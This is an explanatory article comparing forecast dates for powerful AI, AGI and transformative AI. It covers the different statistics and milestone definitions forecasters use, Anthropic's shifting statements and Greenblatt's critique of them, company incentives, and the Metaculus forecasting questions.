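# How forecast dates for powerful AI, AGI and transformative AI compare

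## What a forecast date for advanced AI means

AI forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Companies, forecasting websites, academics and independent research groups publish widely differing dates. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said it expects "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the think tank RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that in early 2026 users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, expected general AI in about 2033. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed AI researchers in 2023, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, the best known of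 those based on computing power, put "transformative AI" at about 2050. Taken at face value, these dates leave between a few months and more than two decades to prepare.

### One forecast, several dates

A forecaster who is candid about the uncertainty spreads probability over many years instead of picking a single date, with some for 2028, some for 2029, and some for the far future or never. Statisticians call this spread a distribution, and people commonly summarize it with one of three dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone (the event being forecast) a 50% chance of having happened. The mode is the single most likely year. The early edge is the date when the chance first becomes large enough to take seriously, often 10%, and the public usually hears it as "as soon as" or "possibly by".

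For advanced AI, these numbers tend to come in the same order. The milestone cannot arrive in the past, but obstacles could delay it for decades, so the probability rises steeply, peaks early and then declines slowly. Suppose a forecaster writes down the following invented numbers at the start of 2027.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
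| 2028 | 8% | 12% |
| 2029 | 12% | 24% |
| 2030 | 10% | 34% |
| 2031 | 8% | 42% |
| 2032 | 6% | 48% |
| 2033 | 5% | 53% |
| 2034 to 2040 | 22% | 75% |
| 2041 to 2060 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | |

One newspaper could report that the milestone may come "as soon as 2028", the year the cumulative probability passes 10%. A second could give 2029 as the most likely year, and a third could give 2033, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. All three would be reporting the same forecast correctly, but a reader who saw 2029 in the spring and 2033 in the autumn would conclude that the forecaster had changed position by four years. The forecast also implies a 76% chance that 2029, the "most likely year", will end without the milestone.

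*Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), gives a real example. It describes the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and is a prominent believer in early dates. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his middle 80% range runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. The most likely period also depends on how the years are grouped. Ord divides the same forecast by US presidential term and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after. The next term is therefore the most likely, even though the most likely single year, 2028, falls in the current one.

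The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared its old mode with newer figures of a different kind. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. Measured from 2027, the year in the scenario's title, the delay looks a year longer. The group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

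Most of those articles had reported another number, the date that the group's computer model gives when every input is set to its median value. That date can differ considerably from the median of the model's simulated futures, and neither may match what the forecaster believes. In AI Futures (2025), Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved the model's median for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

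The combined forecast in the 2023 researcher survey has a median of 2047 but gives a 10% chance by 2027. A headline saying "as soon as 2027" would fit both this forecast and Anthropic's, making academics and Anthropic appear to agree. Ord suspects that a substantial part of the disagreement over dates comes from people describing different parts of similar probability curves. Ord's own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. Someone with that forecast could truthfully say both "it could happen within a few years" and "it will more likely take ten or twenty."

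The early and late ends of a forecast deserve less trust than the middle. Forecasters seldom give a whole probability curve, so a published 10% date may depend more on the choice of curve than on what the forecaster believed. In the survey, each respondent gave three pairs of year and probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, did something similar when it reviewed older forecasts. One was by Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, who had given a better than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the last two points, which put the 10% date at 2024 and the chance by 2030 at 24%. It warned that the fit would miss important parts of what Karnofsky believed.

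### What the date is a date of

Ten milestones recur in these forecasts, including powerful AI, AGI and transformative AI. Powerful AI is Anthropic's term for AI that beats Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks and runs as millions of fast copies. AGI is an older and looser term for AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, and each source sets its own test for it. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

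Two of the milestones come from Metaculus. Weakly general AI arrives when one system passes a short fixed list of tests, and general AI arrives when one system passes a harder list that includes robotics. Two more come from the researcher surveys. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

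The last three milestones come from the AI Futures Project and mainly concern AI companies. An Automated Coder (AC) exists when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the milestone in Kokotajlo's forecast above, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

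The breadth of a milestone probably affects its forecast date the most. A milestone that requires AI to do every task is reached only when AI can do the last and hardest of them. "Most" is much easier to meet than "all", and even "99%" can depend on a few odd cases. Ord points out that the answer to when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs may depend on whether 1% of those jobs stay human for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which has little to do with how capable the AI is. Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by telling respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury.

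The required level of performance also varies, from that of a typical worker to that of an expert or the best person alive, and definitions that share a name can differ on it. Sarma and colleagues follow an earlier survey in defining HLMI as AI that matches an ordinary person in most lines of work. The 2023 survey used the same term for a much higher standard, AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Including physical work raises the standard further, since an AI that could do any desk job might still be unable to wire a house.

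Forecasts also differ in whether they date what AI can do or what people do with it. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: an ability exists, probably inside the company that developed it; widely used products and workflows include it; and its effects on productivity, jobs or security become large enough to measure. The gaps between stages can be long. American factories saw the productivity gains from electrification two to four decades after they began to adopt it. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the old lag may be a poor guide, but the stages remain distinct. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

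Even careful readers can confuse feasibility with adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor (FAOL) as requiring economic deployment, although the survey question told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues think some respondents may have made the same mistake.

Transformative AI differs from the other terms because it is defined only by its effects. A laboratory test could not show that it had arrived, and a very capable system that nobody used would not count. Forecasters have therefore used measurable substitutes, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Ord uses the term for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

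Some definitions require one system that does everything, while others allow a different system for each job. Anthropic's definition also requires that many copies can run, so a brilliant model that was too expensive to run in more than a few copies would not meet it.

| Milestone | Breadth | Level | Type of work | Possible or in use | Ability or effect | Number of systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
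| Powerful AI | Most fields | Above Nobel Prize winners | Mental | Exists and runs at scale | Ability | Millions of copies |
| AGI | Most cognitive tasks | Roughly human | Mental in most versions | Exists | Ability | Varies by source |
| Transformative AI | Open | Open | Either | In use | Effect | Open |
| Weakly general AI | Short list of tests | Set test by test | Mental | Exists | Ability | One |
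| General AI | Harder list of tests | Set test by test | Mental and physical | Exists | Ability | One |
| HLMI | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers | Mental and physical | Possible | Ability | Any number |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Better and cheaper than human workers | Mental and physical | Possible | Ability | Any number |
| AC | Coding at an AI company | Worth more than the company's human engineers | Mental | Exists inside a company | Ability | Any number |
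| SAR | AI research | Worth more than the world's best human researchers | Mental | Exists inside a company | Ability | Any number |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least equal to top experts | Mental | Exists | Ability | Open |

AGI has the vaguest definition in the table, and the vagueness matters more as AI improves. Ord compares the term to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can point to it from the valley, but they can't find its edge once they are in the mist. In February 2026 *Nature* published a piece arguing that the leading models at the time already counted as AGI. Ord sets a somewhat higher bar but agrees that the question is debatable.

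### The conditions attached

Many forecasts hold only if certain things do not happen. The *Timelines Forecast* (2025), published with the *AI 2027* scenario, assumes no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or AI companies, and no significant disruption of supply chains. The survey's HLMI question asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Its FAOL question had no such instruction, and Grace and colleagues mention this as one possible reason the answers to the two questions differed so much.

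A condition of this kind makes the date earlier than in the forecaster's unconditional forecast. Suppose the invented forecaster's 53% chance by the end of 2033 assumes no deliberate slowdown. If the forecaster thinks this assumption is 80% likely to hold, and that a slowdown would reduce the chance by 2033 to 10%, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.53 + 0.2 × 0.10, or about 44%, and the median moves to a later year. Conditions also affect how one scores a forecast. If governments halted the training of large models in 2028 and the milestone failed to appear, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition wasn't met.

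### Five reasons why two dates differ

When two published dates disagree, the gap can come from any of five sources, and usually from several at once.

1. The milestone. The forecasters may be dating different events, as with an AI that can do a job and an economy that has changed because of it.
2. The wording. People give different answers to what is logically the same question. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had to name the year for a given probability put the even-odds date for HLMI 17 years away. Those who had to name the probability for a given year put it 34 years away.
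3. The reported statistic and the conditions. A mode, a median and a 10% point from one curve make three dates, and an assumption of smooth progress makes each of them earlier.
4. The age of the forecast. Cotra's model dates from 2020 and the survey from 2023, and opinion has moved a long way since. On Metaculus the median for AGI was about 2070 in 2020, nearly four decades later than the figure for early 2026.
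5. Real disagreement about how AI will develop. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data in front of them, often reach very different conclusions. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and the researcher Ege Erdil all answered the question about 99% of remote jobs, and their medians were far apart even though their curves overlapped a good deal. Kokotajlo's has since moved later and Erdil's earlier.

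## What Anthropic and other AI companies have said about dates

Anthropic is unusual among AI companies in having an official forecast date. When Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined the forecast in November 2025, he knew of no other AI company with one for AI of this level. Anthropic has worded its forecast in several ways, and some imply a much higher probability than others.

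### Amodei's definition of powerful AI

The term "powerful AI" comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on the good that AI could do, he avoided "AGI" because he found it imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction and hype. He instead described a system with six properties.

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems (AI systems have since proved many), write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
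2. It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can give people instructions, order materials and direct experiments, all with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would.
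4. It has no body, but it can control existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design new ones.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or together on one, with some groups of copies specially trained for particular work.

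Amodei summarizes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Some of its properties are easier to meet than others. Amodei estimated that AI already worked at 10 to 100 times human speed in 2024, since it could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds. The number of copies depends mostly on the size of data centers, which Amodei expected to be large enough by about 2027. Most of the uncertainty about the date therefore comes from the first three properties.

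Those three are open to interpretation. The first covers "most" fields, while the second requires AI to beat the best humans at everything a remote worker might do. Greenblatt also points out that "hours, days, or weeks" could mean the time a person would need for the task or the time the AI spends on it. Under the second reading, a one-week task for an AI that works 50 times as fast as a person would be about a year of human work.

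In a single sentence on the date, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. The year 2026 was the early end of his forecast, and he did not give a median. He discussed the effects of powerful AI separately, as things that might happen in the 5 to 10 years after it arrives.

### How Anthropic's date has changed

In March 2025 Anthropic gave two different forecasts in response to a White House request for advice on an AI action plan. On its website, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this to Amodei's essay, which contains no such statement. In the document it filed with the government, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The forecast on the website is stronger and leaves out most of 2027.

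Both texts shortened the definition to four properties. They left out the millions of copies and their speed, and required abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners, whereas Amodei had required abilities better than theirs. The filing kept the comparison to a country of geniuses, so Anthropic probably did not mean to describe a lesser system. But a reader who saw only the four properties could count a single slow and expensive model as powerful AI.

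The filing also made a firmer claim with a later deadline: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." The presidential term ends in January 2029. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, repeated those words to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025, in testimony titled *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). The testimony also referred to powerful AI emerging "in the next few years", but gave no narrower date.

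In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on AI's dangers, Amodei restated all six properties and wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further. He saw a "decent chance" of it within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few. He argued from scaling laws, the finding that AI improves predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. If the smooth improvement of the past decade continued, AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. Amodei thought progress would probably be even faster, because AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and so helping to build its successors. His date is a judgment about where the trend leads, informed by what he could see of unreleased models, and he presented no formal model or probability curve.

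News outlets did not all keep the hedges in these forecasts. Fortune (2026) did, reporting that powerful AI might arrive "as soon as the next one to two years". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Amodei's "strong belief that within a year or two, we will face" a country of geniuses.

In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei also put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer", which points to a period from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

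The table compares the main wordings. Anthropic gave no percentages for any of them. The percentages for 2025 follow Greenblatt's interpretations, and the others are rough estimates of what the words mean in ordinary English.

| When and where | Wording | Period | Probability it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, essay | "could come as early as" | 2026 or later | 10% to 25% for the earliest date |
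| March 2025, website | "we expect" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Over 50% |
| March 2025, filing | "could emerge as soon as" | Late 2026 or 2027 | About 25% |
| March 2025, filing; December 2025, testimony | "will be built" | By January 2029 | About 80% |
| January 2026, essay | "decent chance" | By January 2028 | 25% to 50% |
| January 2026, essay | "very strong chance" | The next few years | 80% or more |
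| June 2026, essay | "likely", if scaling laws hold | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Over 50%, given the condition |

Whether the date has moved depends on which row one starts from. The earliest date has slipped by about a year. In January 2026 Amodei presented "1–2 years" as what he had written in 2024, but that range meant 2026 when counted from the 2024 essay and 2027 when counted from the 2026 essay. The outer limit of January 2029 has not moved. The delay is between a few months and more than a year if one starts from the website.

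The statements could also come from a single forecast that never changed. Suppose Amodei has believed all along that powerful AI has a 25% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by early 2028 and 80% by January 2029. Every row in the table fits that forecast reasonably well except the website's "we expect". The best-known version of Anthropic's date may therefore be the least representative of what its leaders believed. But according to Greenblatt, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that something like the website's statement was still the company's view, so the wording was not just a mistake.

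By the autumn of 2026, Amodei's emphasis had shifted from when powerful AI would arrive to how to delay it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He took this acceleration, which would normally bring a forecast forward, as a reason to slow down, in the hope of gaining "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability.

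### Greenblatt's analysis

Amodei's description is hard to check, so Greenblatt restated it as three kinds of work that powerful AI should be able to automate.

- AI research and development. AI could keep improving AI with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would.
- Other scientific research. In most relevant fields, AI could do virtually all of the remote work at any one company or laboratory, though there might not be enough computing power to do this at all of them at once.
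- Office work. AI could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to take over perhaps a quarter or more of such work in the United States.

Greenblatt would count the forecast as clearly wrong if AI was obviously capable of none of these at the start of July 2027. He took "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year and added two more to be charitable. Automating AI research is the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. The forecast could count as correct even if the company had not released the system, though Greenblatt expected strong public evidence soon after.

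Greenblatt had to guess how likely Anthropic thought its forecast was, and settled on about 50%. At those odds, one miss would be only modest evidence against Anthropic's judgment, because even a good forecaster's 50% predictions fail half the time. Greenblatt's own figure was about 6%, which already included some deference to Amodei and others who expect very early dates. He still thought powerful AI was plausible within 5 years and more likely than not within 10.

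To find out before July 2027 which view was right, Greenblatt worked out what 2026 would have to look like if Anthropic was correct. He used the sequence of events in the *AI 2027* scenario, where AI of about this level appears in September 2027. He judged that the real world of October 2025 had reached the scenario's June 2025, 27 months before that point. For powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, 17 months after October 2025, each stage would have to take 17/27, or roughly 60%, of its time in the scenario. The table shows the result. Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up a group of workers, here the research engineers at an AI company.

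| Date | Uplift | What AI can do inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Usually completes tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 | Usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | | Does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Does virtually all AI research and development |
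| March 2027 | | Meets the definition of powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower than this. In his median forecast, December 2026 would look like March 2026 in the table, with an uplift of about 1.75 and AI that could usually finish tasks lasting nearly a day.

That forecast came mostly from measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. If the existing trend continued, the time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3 hours at 80%. Greenblatt guessed that real work at an AI company is messier than METR's tasks, and so halved the 16-hour figure to 8 hours, or one working day. For Anthropic's date to hold, AI would have to be able to replace every research engineer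 by then.

Greenblatt thought that even AI that could handle very long tasks might fall short of powerful AI. METR compares AI with good engineers, and AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. A few persistent weaknesses could also delay full automation long after AI could do nearly everything. Because AI progress depends on other inputs besides engineering, such as computing power, Greenblatt estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed it up by only about 70%. He thought powerful AI might arrive one to four years after AI had automated all engineering.

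Greenblatt considered several ways the trend could mislead. Some people expect AI to accelerate AI research well before it can do all the engineering, but given the 70% figure, he doubted that this could happen soon enough. Time horizons might grow ever faster instead of doubling at a steady rate, but to make Anthropic's date plausible, almost all of the acceleration would have to come within the next two doublings. A new method might break the trend, but by his count AI has breakthroughs that large about once a decade. He also rejected the argument that companies had not yet properly scaled up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and that progress would jump when they did.

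Greenblatt had more sympathy for an argument from recent experience. The argument was that eighteen months earlier, AI could barely do software engineering on its own, and now it was fairly good at it. AI also looked likely to reach the top score on every concrete test within a year or two. On this view, people who extrapolate the trend in time horizons are trusting an abstract measure with a short history over what they can plainly see. Greenblatt conceded part of this and gave a 15% chance that AI would be making engineers more than ten times as productive by the end of 2026. But he thought that even if AI had automated all engineering by then, there would still be less than a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027.

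Amodei and Greenblatt disagreed about how soon AI's contribution to its own development would speed up the trend, not about the measurements. Amodei also cited METR in January 2026, for the finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, but a faster pace since the summer is still far from the full automation that Greenblatt's timetable has for the following February.

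Different definitions of powerful AI may also explain part of the gap between 50% and 6%. Greenblatt considered a weaker reading, in which powerful AI could do any single job but could not run a whole research organization without much human help. He set this reading aside because it fitted poorly with the phrase "country of geniuses". If Anthropic meant the weaker version, an early date would be easier to defend.

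Greenblatt also wrote down in advance how events would change his forecast. If AI in June 2026 was tripling the speed of research engineers and usually finishing tasks that take several weeks, as Anthropic's date required, he would raise his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to only perhaps 15%. He would then give 25% by mid-2028 and 50% by the start of 2031. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his dates slightly later, and he thought Anthropic should admit its error and give more weight to measured trends. If progress fell between his timetable and Anthropic's, he would move his dates earlier, and he thought Anthropic should move its date later.

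### The training delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, a decision that affects the company's own forecast. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

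Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the AI Futures Project estimated the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of two to three days. The effect looks small because the delay applies to one training run at Anthropic, while the company's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue.

The delay could make Anthropic's own forecast of "early 2027" wrong if powerful AI had to come from the next Claude model. A training run that starts in January would leave little time before that period ends.

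Amodei announced a second measure, which may have a larger effect. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waits of 14 and 60 days in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI speeds up its own development. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrived 37 days later with the 14-day wait and 126 days later with the 60-day wait. The delays are longer than the waits, presumably because each new generation of models adds another wait. They are still much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, because during each wait researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

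The estimates all come from one group's model and share its assumptions about how much AI helps AI research. But they show how a company's forecast differs from an outsider's. Anthropic has some control over the event it is forecasting, and the people who gave the early date now want the event to happen later.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Leaders at other companies have given dates close to Amodei's, but for different milestones. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, the Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), which would be late 2028 to late 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein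 completed in 1915. An AI could excel at programming and office work and still fail, because passing requires a major new idea.

Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, uses a lower standard called "Minimal AGI", meaning an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. On November 25, 2026, Legg put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). This is the easiest of the company forecasts to score because it has a milestone, a deadline and a probability.

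OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described an internal goal of automating AI research by March 2028, but added that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about" the dates. Greenblatt could not tell how much this was a forecast and how much an ambitious target. The difference matters because a company may set a target it expects to miss in order to focus its staff. The milestone is close to the first of Greenblatt's three kinds of automation, which would have to arrive about a year earlier for Anthropic's date to hold.

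Amodei's forecast differs from these more than the dates suggest. Legg gives a 65% chance of AI with typical human ability by the end of 2027. In January 2026, Amodei saw a "decent chance" that by almost the same date AI would be better than Nobel Prize winners and running in millions of copies. If Legg's milestone comes first, as it almost certainly would, either Amodei expects typical human ability sooner than Legg does or he expects AI to advance from there to genius very quickly. Hassabis might share much of Amodei's view of the next two years and still give a later date, because the general relativity test requires so much originality.

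### Do companies gain from early dates?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies forecast what suits them. Investors will pay more for a share of a product if they believe it will transform the economy within two years, and customers, recruits and governments will take notice too. Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay as partly "a positioning statement" by the head of a company with a share in the trillions of dollars he describes. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects another version of the charge, that Amodei stokes fear to protect Anthropic's market position or slow its competitors.

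The critics can point to Anthropic's March 2025 filing, which used the expected arrival of powerful AI to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China, 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and much wider use of AI in government. All three could help an American AI company and sound more urgent if powerful AI is less than two years away.

Amodei answered the charge about export controls in a note to the January 2026 essay, where he wrote that he would oppose selling advanced chips to China even if powerful AI were much further off. The more general charge is that Anthropic uses regulation to hold back smaller rivals, but two of the state laws it supported, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. By June 2026, Amodei was also asking for a government power to block the release of frontier models,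 including Anthropic's, which few companies would want.

In 2024 Amodei explained that Anthropic had said little about AI's benefits partly because AI companies that praise their own technology can sound like propagandists. He thought spending too much time promoting something you have a stake in was "bad for your soul".

The training delay is stronger evidence because Anthropic gave up time in a close race, but it may not have cost the company money. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but a critic could say that caution is as good for business as speed.

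Spending is another possible test of whether a company believes its own forecast. The Dwarkesh Podcast interview discussed whether Anthropic buys too little computing power for a company that expects a country of geniuses so soon. Such restraint could mean that its leaders are less confident in the date than they suggest. But a careful company would also hold back if it thought the chance was about 50%, since a business that borrows and builds for 2027 could fail if the customers come in 2029.

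Many employees of AI companies share their chief executives' belief. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing that research down, an unlikely request if their aim was to promote their companies' products. But they are not a neutral sample, because people who expect powerful AI soon have more reason than most to work at an AI company, and once there they spend their days with colleagues who agree. This can bias their views even if they are sincere. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI as early as Amodei did, though he thought many expected it only somewhat later.

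Company leaders know things that outsiders don't. Amodei based part of his January 2026 forecast on models that Anthropic had not yet released. Outsiders cannot easily separate that knowledge from the incentive to sound confident, and they cannot check a forecast for a distant date until that date arrives. Greenblatt proposed that companies publish forecasts for the months in between. The only one he could find from Anthropic was Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by about September 2025, which Greenblatt judged had not come true.

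## Metaculus forecasts for weakly general and general AI

Unlike most AI companies, Metaculus publishes written rules for deciding whether a milestone has arrived and probabilities for the whole range of possible dates. It has separate questions on "weakly general" and "general" AI. In July 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and 8 November 2030 for general AI, from about 1,900.

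### How Metaculus produces a date

Anyone can sign up to forecast on Metaculus. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that its users stake no money, unlike traders on prediction markets such as Polymarket. They earn scores for accuracy and compete for leaderboard places and, in tournaments, cash prizes. Metaculus doesn't select forecasters for their knowledge of AI, but they aren't a random sample of the public either, because they are interested enough in the arrival of general AI to forecast it without being paid.

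For a question about a date, each forecaster uses sliders to draw a probability curve over the years, and can put some probability beyond the last year on the chart. Metaculus takes each forecaster's most recent forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest, and gives the one in place *n* a weight proportional to e^√n. It then uses those weights to average the curves. The published lower quartile, median and upper quartile are the dates by which the combined curve reaches a cumulative probability of 25%, 50% and 75%.

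This formula gives much more weight to recent forecasts. If all 1,800 forecasts for weakly general AI were still active, the newest 60 or so would have half the total weight. The median can therefore move by months when a few dozen people change their forecasts.

By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. On a question open for 20 years, a forecast can therefore remain in the average for two years without being renewed, though old forecasts have very little weight.

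The quartiles combine disagreement between forecasters with each forecaster's own uncertainty, so they are not the range in which half of the forecasters' best guesses fall. If the forecasters agreed completely but had little idea of the date, the quartiles would still be far apart.

### The tests for weakly general AI

Weakly general AI is a single "unified" software system that can pass four tests, all of which the question describes as easy for a typical college-educated person.

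1. A Turing test, in which judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The system must do well enough to win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest. According to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, this means convincing judges that the human is the AI. Metaculus administrators have interpreted the test as adversarial, with reasonably well-informed judges.
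2. Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to know that "it" is the trophy. The system must score at least 90% on a version where people also score that well.
3. The mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The system must match the 75th percentile of students, which was a score of 600 in 2016, working only from images of the pages.
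4. *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari video game. The system must learn to explore all 24 rooms from the screen images and standard controls, with less than 100 hours of play.

"Unified" means that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress during the game. The rule is meant to exclude four separate programs presented as one.

### The tests for general AI

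The general AI question also requires a unified system, but its four tests are harder.

1. A two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favor the human and to expose the machine.
2. A robotic assembly task. Given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, the system must put together a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent.
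3. A broad knowledge test called MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The system must average 90% overall and score at least 75% in every subject.
4. A programming test called APPS. The system must solve 90% of the problems at the level of a job interview, with one attempt at each.

No test on either list requires original work. A system could meet both definitions without proving a new theorem or running a project for a week.

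### How the forecasts have moved

Both medians have fallen by decades since 2020, but not steadily. The table shows the medians on dates for which figures are available.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2051 | About 2070 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | |
| Early 2025 | | Mid-2030 |
| Early 2026 | | About 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
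| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The 2020 figure for weakly general AI comes from The Decoder, which reported a median of January 2026 and described it as about 25 years earlier than the forecast of early 2020. The October 2022 figure appears in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament held that year. The median was even earlier than January 2026, at 18 October 2025, when a user of the play-money prediction market Manifold opened *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*.

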